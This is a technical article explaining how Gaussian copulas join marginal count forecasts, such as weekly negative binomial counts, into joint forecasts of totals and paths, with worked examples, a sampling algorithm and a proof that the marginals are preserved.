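# Gaussian copulas for joint forecasts of dependent counts

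## Why the forecast of a total needs a joint distribution

A Gaussian copula joins several probability distributions into one joint distribution, using the pattern of dependence of the multivariate normal distribution and leaving each original distribution unchanged. Forecasters of counts use it when they already have a usable distribution for each future week's sales, hospital admissions or machine failures, but need one for a quantity that spans the weeks, usually the total. Elementary probability shows that the weekly distributions alone do not determine the distribution of that quantity.

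A forecaster works at one time, the forecast origin, and looks ahead a number of periods, the horizon. The marginal forecast for a horizon is the distribution of the count at that time alone. A joint forecast is a single distribution over the counts at all horizons. It gives a probability to every path, which is one complete outcome, such as 3, 0, 7, 5 for four weeks in order. A forecaster can recover each marginal from the joint forecast by ignoring the other weeks, but needs an additional assumption to build the joint forecast from the marginals.

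Many forecasting systems produce only marginal distributions. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* that leading pretrained forecasting models, among them TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, produce one distribution per future step and no joint distribution. Public health has had the same problem with submission formats. Teams submitting to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave point predictions or a set of quantiles for each target. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the quantile format keeps no information about correlation between outcomes.

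### Distributions for counts

Two functions describe a marginal forecast completely. The distribution function F(x) is the probability that the count is at most x. The quantile function takes a probability u and returns the smallest count x with F(x) ≥ u. It is defined this way because F jumps at the whole numbers and is flat between them, so for most values of u no count gives F(x) = u exactly. The statistical software R uses the same definition.

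The simplest distribution for a count is the Poisson, which gives k events the probability e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number of events, or rate. It suits events that occur independently at a known rate. Its variance is also λ, so it has no separate parameter for spread. Real counts usually vary more than this, and ignoring the excess, called overdispersion, makes a forecast too confident. Berry and West (2018) forecast daily supermarket sales in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, and they warn that conditionally Poisson forecasts can be centered in roughly the right place and still miss the infrequent extremes.

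The negative binomial distribution adds the missing parameter. With mean μ and size r, its variance is μ + μ²/r, so a small r means a lot of overdispersion, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as r grows. R Documentation's *NegBinomial* gives the probability of k events as Γ(k+r) / (Γ(r) k!) · p^r (1−p)^k, where p = r/(r+μ) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. It also describes the distribution as a Poisson count whose rate is drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution on the positive numbers. The Poisson scatter contributes μ to the variance, and not knowing the rate contributes μ²/r.

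The running example from here on is a forecast of four weekly counts, N₁ to N₄, each negative binomial with mean 4 and size 2. The variance of each is 4 + 16/2 = 12, three times the Poisson figure. Here p = 1/3, and the distribution function is

F(k) = 1 − (2/3)^(k+1) · (1 + (k+1)/3).

The chance of a week with no events is F(0) = 1/9, compared with about 1/55 for a Poisson count with the same mean. The chance of ten or more events is 7.5%, compared with 0.8% for the Poisson. The median is 3, since F(2) is 0.41 and F(3) is 0.54. We simplify by giving all four weeks the same marginal, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow, but actual forecasts usually widen with the horizon.

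### What the marginals settle and what they leave open

Let S = N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ be the four-week total. Its mean is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, whatever the dependence between the weeks, because expectations add. OTexts' *12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates* gives an example with Australian gas production, in which six monthly point forecasts add up to 281.8 and 10,000 simulated six-month totals average 281.7. Prediction intervals are harder, according to the same section, because forecast errors in different months are correlated.

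The variance of a sum shows where that correlation enters:

Var(S) = Σ Var(Nᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Nᵢ, Nⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. The covariance of two counts is the expected product of their deviations from their means, and it equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. "Correlation" here is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the counts themselves, the count correlation. The marginals fix every term in the first sum and none in the second.

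If every pair of the four weekly counts has correlation ρ, each of the six covariances is 12ρ, and the variance of the total is 4 × 12 + 2 × 6 × 12ρ = 48 + 144ρ. Independent weeks have ρ = 0, which gives a variance of 48 and a standard deviation of 6.9. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 120 and the standard deviation is 11.0. The variance is largest when the counts are comonotone, meaning that they are all increasing functions of one random variable. Since the four marginals are identical, the four counts are then equal in every path, and the total is four times the first count. Its variance is 16 × 12 = 192 and its standard deviation is 13.9, twice the value for independent weeks, even though the weekly forecasts are the same.

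Dependence can also be negative. A busy week may use up demand that would otherwise have come later, and then the variance of the total drops below 48. It cannot reach zero in this example, because a single week can exceed 16.

Dependence between weeks can change the probability of a particular event by much more than it changes the standard deviation of the total. If the weekly counts are independent, the chance of no events in four weeks is (1/9)⁴, or 1 in 6,561. If they are comonotone, one empty week means all four are empty, and the chance is 1/9. The two joint forecasts agree on every weekly probability but differ by a factor of 729 on this event. This example proves for counts what *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves for continuous outcomes, which is that any given set of marginals is shared by at least two joint distributions that disagree about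 events that depend on the path.

Independence is as specific an assumption as any other, even when used as a default, and it is a poor one for most series. Baron and colleagues call it the naive approach and show the jagged paths it produces, in which a high value at one step has no bearing on the value at the next.

A forecaster who needs only one total can avoid modelling the joint distribution by fitting a model to past four-week totals and forecasting the next one directly. The US hub did something similar when it collected cumulative deaths as a separate target alongside weekly deaths. However, separate four-week blocks give a quarter as many observations as weekly data, the forecast covers only that window, and it may not agree with the weekly forecasts. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) add in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic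 model outputs* that quantiles of cumulative quantities still lose part of the information in the joint distribution.

### Where the dependence comes from

The relevant dependence is among the future counts, conditional on what the forecaster knows at the forecast origin. It can differ from the measured autocorrelation of the series, and the difference is easiest to see when the forecaster does not know the underlying level.

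Suppose weekly demand varies independently around a constant mean, which the forecaster has to estimate. If the estimate is too low, it is too low for all four weeks of a four-week forecast. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, split the variance of the total error over L periods into two parts. The scatter of demand around its mean contributes Lσ², where σ² is the variance of demand in one period. The error in the estimate contributes L² times the variance of the estimate, because the same error enters the total L times. If the estimate is the average of the last four weeks, its variance is σ²/4, and the forecast errors for any two future weeks have correlation 0.2. The error variance for a four-week total is then 8σ². Adding the four weekly error variances ignores the correlation and gives only 5σ², which makes the standard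 deviation about a fifth too small. Prak and colleagues find that the usual calculations can leave safety stocks, the extra inventory that firms hold against high demand, up to 30% too low.

In the running example, each weekly count is negative binomial, so it can be described as Poisson with an uncertain rate that follows a gamma distribution with mean 4 and variance 8. The four weeks could each draw a separate rate or all share one. Independent draws make the counts independent, and the total then has variance 48. If the weeks share one rate, each pair of counts has covariance 8 and correlation 2/3, and the variance of the total rises to 144. The weekly forecasts are identical in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell which is right by checking them one at a time.

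A second source of dependence is shocks that persistently shift the level of demand. In *On non-negative auto-correlated integer demand processes*, van Hezewijk, Dellaert and van Jaarsveld (2023) explain that when early demand is above expectation, later demand is likely to be too. They review a 1999 model by Graves in which each period's shock shifts the mean of all later periods by a fraction α of its size. With α = 0.2, a shock in the first week enters a four-week total with weight 1.6, because it counts in full in the first week and a fifth of it counts in each of the next three. Later shocks have weights 1.4, 1.2 and 1. Summing the squared weights gives the total a variance of 6.96σ², where σ² is now the variance of one shock. The four weekly forecast variances sum to only 4.24σ², so ignoring the covariances understates the standard deviation of the total by about 22%.

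Inventory practice often uses an even cruder rule, σ√L, which gives a variance of 4σ² here. Snyder, Koehler and Ord (2017) offer a correction for this case of a drifting mean in *Lead time demand for simple exponential smoothing*. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) cites older findings that stockouts become larger and more frequent when successive demands are correlated. Graves's model has normal shocks and permits negative demand, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for modelling small counts.

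The third source is common causes across series. The total may run over products or hospitals in the same week as well as over weeks, and the variance formula is the same. A holiday raises the sales of many items at once, so a forecaster who is unsure how large the effect will be is unsure about all of them together. Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, model such shared effects with latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that enter the model of every series, with a separate coefficient for each series. *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026) traces the idea of a shared cause to Lindley and Singpurwalla, who in 1986 let the components of a system share a random environment, and to later authors who applied it to mortgage defaults and other count series.

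### Other questions that need the whole path

Totals are the most common reason to want a joint forecast, but many other quantities need one too. Berry and West list cumulative sales up to each day of a fortnight, the number of days with no sales, and the chance that cumulative sales pass a given level. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) gives an example from economics, in which a forecaster has a separate distribution for growth in each quarter and must combine them into a joint distribution to forecast next year's average. For epidemics, the size and timing of the peak matter as much as the sum. Sherratt and colleagues used 5,920 simulated paths from five modelling teams to report that 10% of the paths exceeded the previous year's cumulative total, which they could not have calculated from quantiles for each week.

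Positive dependence makes some bad events less likely. If the four weeks are independent, the chance that at least one brings ten or more events is 1 − (0.925)⁴, about 27%. If they are comonotone, the chance is only 7.5%, because either all four weeks reach ten events or none does. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the risk of a high peak week, even though it would understate the risk of a high total. Dependence between weeks also affects when a series first crosses a threshold and how long it stays past it. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the independence calculation typically underestimates persistence when a series has positive autocorrelation.

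The need for a joint distribution is clearest in conditional forecasts. If the first week has no events, the expected number in the remaining three weeks is still 12 under independence. It falls to 4 under the single shared rate, because an empty week is evidence of a low rate, and to 0 under comonotone counts.

Together with the weekly marginals, a table of correlations determines the variance of the total, but not the probability that all four weeks are empty. Suppose the weekly counts are comonotone with probability one half and independent otherwise. Every correlation between counts is then 0.5, and the probability of no events is 5.6%. Now suppose instead that each week's rate is the sum of a shared gamma part with mean 3 and a separate gamma part with mean 1, chosen so that the weekly marginals stay the same. Every correlation between counts is again 0.5, but the probability of no events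 is 0.4%.

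## How a copula joins marginal distributions of counts

Many joint forecasts share the same weekly marginals, and choosing a copula selects one of these forecasts. A copula is a joint distribution function for variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. For two weeks, C(u, v) is the probability that the first uniform variable is at most u and the second is at most v. If v is 1, the second condition always holds, so C(u, 1) = u.

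To turn a copula into a joint forecast of counts, a forecaster fills its arguments with cumulative probabilities from the marginals:

P(N₁ ≤ x₁, …, N_d ≤ x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

Here d is the number of weeks and Fᵢ is the distribution function for week i. Abe Sklar published the result behind this formula in 1959, and it has two directions:

- For any joint distribution, at least one copula satisfies the formula.
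- For any copula and any marginals, the formula defines a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals.

Textbooks state both directions together as Sklar's theorem. *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (Geenens, 2023) translates the French original, in which Sklar stated the pieces only as separate theorems. The second direction is the third of these.

Forecasters need only the second direction of the theorem, because the first starts from a joint distribution, which they lack. They have marginals and choose a copula, and by the theorem the two combine into a proper joint distribution. The marginals are unchanged because setting every other argument of the copula to 1 leaves Fᵢ(xᵢ). The theorem holds for any copula, so a joint forecast can be a valid distribution even if its copula was badly chosen.

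The first direction implies that a forecaster who may use any copula can represent every joint forecast. Gaussian copulas cannot represent them all. For example, a forecast that is comonotone with probability one half and independent otherwise has a copula, the average of the comonotone and independence copulas, but no Gaussian copula reproduces it.

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution:

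C(u₁, …, u_d; R) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u₁), …, Φ⁻¹(u_d)).

Each uᵢ is a cumulative probability, such as the 1/9 chance that a week has no events. Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A standard normal variable is therefore at or below the level Φ⁻¹(uᵢ) with probability uᵢ, and for uᵢ = 1/9 that level is about −1.22. Φ_R is the joint distribution function of d standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z_d, called the latent normals, whose correlation matrix is R. It gives the probability that every Zᵢ is at or below its level Φ⁻¹(uᵢ).

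R has ones on its diagonal, and each off-diagonal entry is the latent correlation between two weeks. Four weeks form six pairs, so the forecaster has to choose six correlations. The copula does not depend on the means and variances of the normal variables because, as Smith (2021) explains in *Implicit Copulas*, converting each variable to a uniform one removes them. Smith also notes that the copula of any subset of the variables is Gaussian, with the matching rows and columns of R as its correlation matrix. The joint forecast for the first two weeks therefore depends on one latent correlation, and adding a fifth week does not change the joint forecast for the first four.

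Two choices of R give the reference cases from the weekly example. If R is the identity matrix, the latent normals are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly normal, independent. The copula is the product u₁u₂…u_d, and the counts are independent. If every latent correlation is 1, the latent normals are all the same variable. That variable is below all the levels exactly when it is below the lowest one, so the copula is the smallest of u₁, …, u_d, and the counts are comonotone.

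*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) shows that, for two variables, C(u, v) never falls as the latent correlation rises. It equals max(u + v − 1, 0), its lowest possible value, at a correlation of −1, uv at 0, and min(u, v) at 1. In the running example, the chance that the first two weeks are both empty is C(1/9, 1/9), which is 1.2% at a latent correlation of 0, 3.8% at 0.5 and 11.1% at 1.

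### The probability of particular counts

The copula formula gives the probability that each count is *at most* some value. To find the probability that the first two counts are exactly a and b, start with C(F(a), F(b)), the chance that N₁ ≤ a and N₂ ≤ b. Subtract the outcomes in which N₁ is below a, and then those in which N₂ is below b. This takes away twice the outcomes in which both are too low, so add them back once:

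P(N₁ = a, N₂ = b) = C(F(a), F(b)) − C(F(a−1), F(b)) − C(F(a), F(b−1)) + C(F(a−1), F(b−1)).

The four terms are the values of C at the corners of a rectangle. In terms of the latent normals, the first count equals a when Z₁ lies between Φ⁻¹(F(a−1)) and Φ⁻¹(F(a)), and the second equals b when Z₂ lies in the corresponding interval for b. The probability of the pair (a, b) is the probability that the bivariate normal point (Z₁, Z₂) lies in the rectangle formed by these two intervals.

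Take one event in each of the first two weeks, with latent correlation 0.5. The relevant cumulative probabilities are F(0) = 1/9 and F(1) = 7/27, so both latent normals must lie between −1.22 and −0.65. The four corners give

0.1268 − 0.0656 − 0.0656 + 0.0376 = 0.033.

If the weeks were independent, the probability would be (4/27)², or 0.022. The table compares this event with three others, and its middle column uses a latent correlation of 0.5 for every pair of weeks.

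| Event | Independent | Latent correlation 0.5 | Comonotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 both empty | 1.2% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| One event in each of weeks 1 and 2 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| Week 1 empty, one event in week 2 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| All four weeks empty | 0.015% | 1.1% | 11.1% |

As dependence increases, the third event becomes more likely at first and then impossible. Moderate dependence makes the pair more likely because 0 and 1 are both low counts, but comonotone counts with identical marginals must be equal. Even moderate dependence has a large effect over several weeks. In the last row, a latent correlation of 0.5 makes four empty weeks about 70 times as likely as under independence.

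The same inclusion and exclusion works for d counts, but each count contributes a choice between F(a) and F(a−1), so the rectangle becomes a box with 2^d corners. Four weeks need up to 16 evaluations of the copula, thirteen weeks up to 8,192, and a year of weekly counts up to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Each zero count halves the number of evaluations, because F(−1) = 0 and C is 0 whenever one of its arguments is 0. The path 3, 0, 7, 5 therefore needs 8 evaluations instead of 16. *Novel Tau-Informed Initialization for Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Copulas with Discrete Margins* (Van Es and Cantoni, 2025) uses this saving to fit Gaussian copulas to low counts, where the amount of computation depends mainly on how many counts are positive.

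Each corner is also a multivariate normal probability, which has no closed form. Software can instead integrate the normal density over the whole box, and Nikoloulopoulos's *A survey on multivariate copula-based models for multivariate discrete response data* lists several algorithms that do so. If all the latent correlations are equal and positive, the integral reduces to one dimension, however many weeks there are. The 1.1% in the table comes from such an integral.

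Even with a fast algorithm for the probability of one path, the distribution of a total is hard to compute because many paths can give the same total. A four-week total of 16 can arise in 969 ways, from 16, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 16, and each is a separate box. To avoid enumerating them, the forecaster can simulate paths by drawing a set of latent normals, converting each to a count, adding up the counts and repeating. The share of simulated paths with a total of 16 estimates the probability of that total, and the same paths can be used to estimate the probability of any other event.

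The accuracy of that share depends on the probability being estimated and the number of draws, but not on the number of weeks. *On the estimation of normal copula discrete regression models* (2013) includes a test with five normal variables, each pair with correlation 0.3. The chance that all five lie between −1 and 1 is 0.176, and estimates from 10,000 plain random draws had a standard deviation of 0.004, which is accurate enough for most forecasts of totals. Counting paths works badly for the probability of one particular long path, which may never turn up in 10,000 draws. Forecasters rarely need this probability, but statisticians who fit R by maximum likelihood do, so the box calculation still matters to them.

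### Two yes/no counts

For example, suppose each of two counts is 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each, and the latent correlation is 0.5. Then F(0) = 1/2 and Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, so a count is 0 when its latent normal is at or below 0, and 1 otherwise.

To find the chance that both are 0, write Z₂ = 0.5 Z₁ + √0.75 W, where W is a standard normal variable independent of Z₁. Plotted in the plane, the point (Z₁, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The conditions Z₁ ≤ 0 and Z₂ ≤ 0 each allow half the plane, with a boundary line through the origin, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of 90° + arcsin(0.5) = 120°. That is a third of the full circle. For a general latent correlation ρ, the wedge gives

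C(1/2, 1/2; ρ) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

with the angle in radians. Meyer traces this formula back to Stieltjes in 1889. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

The chance that both counts are 1, calculated from the four corners, is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. The two outcomes with a single 1 split the remaining third equally, so the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. If the counts were independent, these probabilities would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean total is 1 in both cases, but the dependence raises the variance from 1/2 to 2/3.

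The simple answer depends on both probabilities being 1/2, which puts both boundaries through the origin. If each event instead has probability p, the chance that both occur is Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(p), Φ⁻¹(p)), in the notation of *COSTA* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments. In general, this has to be evaluated numerically.

### Why counts do not determine their copula

In the two-count example, the joint distribution depends on the choice of copula only through its value at one point, C(1/2, 1/2) = 1/3. The other corners lie on the edges of the unit square, where all copulas are equal. Any copula with C(1/2, 1/2) = 1/3, Gaussian or not, therefore produces the same joint distribution.

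*A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) uses two Bernoulli variables, which take only the values 0 and 1, to explain why more than one copula can fit the same joint distribution of counts. Let the first variable be 0 with probability p, the second with probability q, and both with probability r. A copula C fits if and only if C(p, q) = r. In general, the joint distribution fixes the copula only where each argument is a value that the marginal distribution function takes. For the weekly counts, these values are 0, 1/9, 7/27, 11/27 and so on up to 1. Between these grid points, the copula can change without altering the probability of any path. A continuous distribution function takes every value between 0 and 1, so continuous variables have only one copula.

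The copulas that fit can differ widely. Genest and Neslehova measure the spread with Kendall's tau, which is the probability that two variables move in the same direction between two independent draws of the pair, minus the probability that they move in opposite directions. For continuous variables, tau therefore runs from −1 to 1. Their formula for Bernoulli variables gives a range from −5/9 to 8/9 in the two-count example, where the Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5 has a tau of 1/3. Some of the other copulas that fit have strong negative dependence between the underlying uniforms, but the counts they generate are positively dependent and have the same joint distribution as those from the Gaussian copula. Genest and Neslehova expect the problem to be worst when the counts concentrate on a few values.

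They also give an example in which two dependent uniform variables produce independent binary ones. The first variable, U, is uniform on [0, 1], and a fair coin toss decides whether the second is U or 1 − U. The two are dependent, since each determines the other up to the coin toss. But the indicators of whether each is above 1/2 are independent, because C(1/2, 1/2) = 1/4, as it is for the independence copula.

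This ambiguity doesn't affect a single forecast. The forecaster chose the copula, so there is no need to infer it from the counts, and every copula that fits gives the same probabilities for every path and every total. The ambiguity matters when the forecaster keeps the copula but changes the marginals, as happens with each new forecast. With the U-or-1−U copula, the probability that the first two weekly counts are both zero is 1/18, or 5.6%, compared with 1.2% if the weeks are independent. These probabilities differ by a factor of 4.5, even though no amount of coin-tossing data could distinguish the U-or-1−U copula from the independence copula.

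Statisticians disagree about how serious the copula's non-uniqueness is. Nikoloulopoulos calls it a theoretical issue with no bearing on modelling dependence, and sees no harm in assuming a parametric family such as the Gaussian. Faugeras (2017), in *Inference for copula modeling of discrete data*, warns that parametric copulas can lead to impossible models for discrete data. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, accepts that any copula combined with any discrete marginals gives a valid joint distribution, but denies that the chosen copula has any special link to that distribution.

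Geenens's deeper objection is that, for counts, a copula no longer separates dependence from the marginals. For two yes/no variables, Geenens prefers the odds ratio, which is the probability of two zeros times that of two ones, divided by the product of the probabilities of the two mixed outcomes. In the two-count example it is (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/6 × 1/6) = 4. Multiplying the rows and columns of the probability table by constants changes the marginals but not this ratio. In *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, Lin (2026) rescales a table with unequal marginals to get the same table of thirds and sixths.

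A fixed latent correlation does not keep the odds ratio fixed. If we record each week in the running example only as empty or not, the probability of "empty" is 1/9 instead of 1/2, and a latent correlation of 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 5.7 instead of 4. Holding the ratio at 4 would lower the chance of two empty weeks from 3.8% to 3.1%. Both rules are meant to carry the same dependence over to new marginals, but they give different forecasts. Geenens, Kojadinovic and Martini (2025), in *The empirical discrete copula process*, extend the rescaling idea to many variables and define a discrete copula that is unique under mild conditions. Their estimation theory covers counts with a finite number of possible values, so it does not yet apply to the negative binomial.

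The objection is strong against reading a latent correlation as a pure measure of dependence between counts, but weaker against using one to build a forecast, where the accuracy of the resulting joint distribution is what matters. Genest and Neslehova similarly conclude that copula models remain a valid way to construct joint distributions with discrete marginals, and they recommend them without qualification for simulation and for testing how sensitive a result is to dependence. The copula's parameter also keeps its direction, since raising the latent correlation of two counts never lowers the chance that both are at or below given values. But Genest and Neslehova urge caution in interpreting that parameter and in estimating it, because rank-based methods that work for continuous data can be badly biased for counts.

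## The quantile transform and why the marginals stay exact

A forecaster simulates from a Gaussian copula by drawing correlated latent normals and turning each one into a count. The conversion is the quantile transform,

Nᵢ = Qᵢ(Φ(Zᵢ)),

where Qᵢ is the quantile function of the marginal forecast for week i. Φ turns the latent normal into a probability between 0 and 1, and Qᵢ returns the count at that point in the week's distribution. A latent normal of 0, for example, always becomes the median, which is 3 in the running example.

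### Drawing a path

The full algorithm for d weeks is short:

1. Factor the correlation matrix as R = LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. This is the Cholesky factorization, and most numerical software includes it.
2. Draw d independent standard normals, E₁ to E_d.
3. Correlate them by computing Z = LE.
4. Compute Uᵢ = Φ(Zᵢ) for each week.
5. Set Nᵢ to the smallest count x with Fᵢ(x) ≥ Uᵢ.
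6. Return to step 2 for the next path.

Step 3 gives the right correlations because E has the identity matrix I as its covariance matrix, so LE has covariance matrix LILᵀ = R. For two weeks with latent correlation ρ, step 3 sets Z₁ = E₁ and Z₂ = ρE₁ + √(1−ρ²) E₂.

With a latent correlation of 0.6 and independent normal draws of 0.40 and −0.30, the latent normals are Z₁ = 0.40 and Z₂ = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.8 × (−0.30) = 0, and their uniforms are 0.655 and 0.5. In the running example, F(4) = 0.649 is just below 0.655 and F(5) = 0.737 is above it, so the first count is 5. The second count is 3, because F(2) = 0.407 is below 0.5 and F(3) = 0.539 is above it. Without correlation, the second latent normal would be −0.30 and its uniform 0.382, so the second count would be 2.

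With a latent correlation of 0.6 between every pair of weeks, the third and fourth rows of L are (0.6, 0.3, 0.742, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.202, 0.714). Two more independent normal draws, 1.10 and −0.80, complete the path.

| Week | Independent normal | Latent normal | Uniform | Count | Count without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.655 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 3 | 2 |
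| 3 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.833 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.421 | 3 | 1 |

The correlated path has a total of 18 and the uncorrelated one 16. The correlated path also stays closer to its first value.

The algorithm allows each week to have a different marginal. Jia, Kechagias and colleagues (2020), in *Count Time Series Modeling with Gaussian Copulas*, let the distribution function change over time to include known influences on the counts, and they recommend leaving the latent series unchanged. A forecaster who expects a price promotion in week 3 would therefore change F₃ but not R.

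### The proof

The claim is that P(Nᵢ ≤ x) = Fᵢ(x) for every week i and every count x.

1. *Zᵢ is standard normal.* It is a weighted sum of independent standard normals, so it is normal with mean 0. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights in row i of L. That sum is the i-th diagonal entry of LLᵀ = R, which is 1. In the worked draw, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
2. *Uᵢ is uniform.* For any u between 0 and 1, P(Φ(Zᵢ) ≤ u) = P(Zᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(u)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)) = u.
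3. *Qᵢ(u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ Fᵢ(x).* By definition, Qᵢ(u) is the smallest count k with Fᵢ(k) ≥ u. If u ≤ Fᵢ(x), then x is one of the counts that qualify, so the smallest of them is at most x. Conversely, suppose Qᵢ(u) ≤ x. Since Fᵢ never decreases, Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fᵢ(Qᵢ(u)), and this is at least u because Qᵢ(u) itself qualifies.
4. *The count has the right distribution.* Combining these, P(Nᵢ ≤ x) = P(Qᵢ(Uᵢ) ≤ x) = P(Uᵢ ≤ Fᵢ(x)) = Fᵢ(x).

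The third step deals with the jumps in F. Wacker (2023), in *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses*, proves this step for distribution functions in general. The proof doesn't require F to be continuous, only that F never decreases and takes its upper value at each jump, which is true of every distribution function.

R must be a valid correlation matrix for L to exist, but the proof does not use its off-diagonal entries either, only the fact that its diagonal entries are 1. Changing the latent correlation from 0.6 to 0 or −0.3 therefore changes the joint forecast but not any of the four weekly forecasts.

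Because the marginals stay exact, one can be replaced without refitting the dependence. Burger, Lesaffre and Martina (2026), in *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for repeated count outcomes using negative binomial margins*, do this with data from a trial of an overactive bladder drug, in which some patients' later counts of incontinence episodes are missing. One of their analyses fills in a treated patient's missing counts using the mean of the placebo group. The marginals for those visits change, but the same R links them to the counts the patient had already recorded.

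Continuity does matter when going from counts back to uniforms. Genest and Neslehova point out that F(N) is not uniform when N is a count. In the running example, F(N) is at most 0.2 only when the week's count is 0, which has probability 1/9 instead of 0.2. F also doesn't undo Q, since F(Q(0.5)) = F(3) = 0.539. *A necessary and sufficient condition for convergence in distribution* (2025) shows that F(Q(u)) = u exactly when u is one of the values F takes. An observed count of 5 is compatible with any uniform between 0.649 and 0.737, so a statistician who wants to recover latent normals from past counts has to allow for the whole interval. Burger and colleagues do so by repeatedly drawing a position within it while fitting the model.

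### When the latent variance is not 1

If Zᵢ has standard deviation s instead of 1, the first step of the proof fails and the count has a different distribution:

P(Nᵢ ≤ x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(x))/s).

This equals Fᵢ(x) only if s = 1 or Fᵢ(x) happens to be 1/2.

The marginals stay exact only if each latent normal has variance 1. If the forecaster in the worked draw omits the weight of 0.8 on the second normal, Z₂ = 0.6E₁ + E₂ has variance 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. The chance of an empty second week then rises from 11.1% to 14.8%, the chance of ten or more events rises from 7.5% to 10.9%, and the mean rises from 4 to about 4.3. A variance above 1 puts too many uniforms near 0 and 1, and therefore too many counts in both tails, while a variance below 1 puts too few there. Dividing each latent normal by its standard deviation corrects the error, as does rescaling the covariance matrix to a unit diagonal before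 factoring it.

Numerical repairs to R can cause the same error. A matrix assembled from estimated correlations may have negative or near-zero eigenvalues, which make the Cholesky factorization fail or become unstable. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which adds copulas to pretrained forecasting models, raises any eigenvalue below 10⁻⁶ to that value. This also increases the diagonal entries, so the paper rescales them to 1 before factoring.

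Copulas that a neural network learns from data may lack uniform marginals. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) makes this criticism of TACTiS-2, a forecasting model with a learned copula. Sampling from such a copula can change the marginal forecasts even if the marginal part of the model is correct.

### What exactness does not cover

The proof takes each Fᵢ as given, so it holds even when Fᵢ is wrong. If four counts each have a true weekly mean of 5 but a forecast mean of 4, the simulated totals average 16 instead of 20 whatever R is. A higher latent correlation would widen the forecast of the total and might bring more outcomes inside its intervals, but it would hide the error in the means without correcting it.

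A forecaster can also supply the wrong distribution by mistaking a conditional forecast for a marginal one. Many count models are Poisson given a random rate, but the resulting counts are not marginally Poisson, as *Poisson Count Time Series* (Kong and Lund, 2023) points out. In the running example, a forecaster who entered a Poisson distribution with mean 4 would get simulated counts with exactly the specified variance of 4, when the variance should be 12.

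#### Marginals known only at a few quantiles

Many pretrained forecasting models output only nine quantiles per step, at levels 0.1 to 0.9. The transform needs Qᵢ(u) for every u, so the forecaster has to fill the gaps first. Baron and colleagues interpolate linearly between the quantiles and attach exponential tails. Choi and colleagues also interpolate linearly, after sorting any quantiles that are out of order, and for u above 0.9 they use

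Q(u) = q₀.₉ + (q₀.₉ − q₀.₈) log₂(0.1/(1−u)),

where q₀.₈ and q₀.₉ are the two highest quantiles they use. The copula then preserves this completed distribution, which may differ from the one the quantiles came from.

In the running example, the 80% and 90% quantiles are 6 and 9, so the formula gives a 99% quantile of 19, but the true value is 15. The matching formula for the lower tail gives −1 at u = 0.05, so a count forecast needs a floor at zero. Interpolation also produces mostly fractional values. Rounding them to the nearest whole number raises the chance of an empty week from 11% to 15%, while rounding up lowers it to 10%. For small counts, it is safer to fit a count distribution to the quantiles and use its quantile function.

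#### Conditional forecasts

A joint forecast implies a conditional forecast for the second week once the first week's count is known. The forecasting model may also be able to produce a forecast for the second week by updating on that count, but the copula construction doesn't guarantee that the two forecasts agree.

Suppose ten events occur in the first week. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the copula implies a mean of about 7.3 for the second week. The mean would be 8 if the weeks shared a single gamma-distributed rate and would stay at 4 if they were independent. Preserving the marginals therefore does not determine how much the first week's count should change the forecast for the second.

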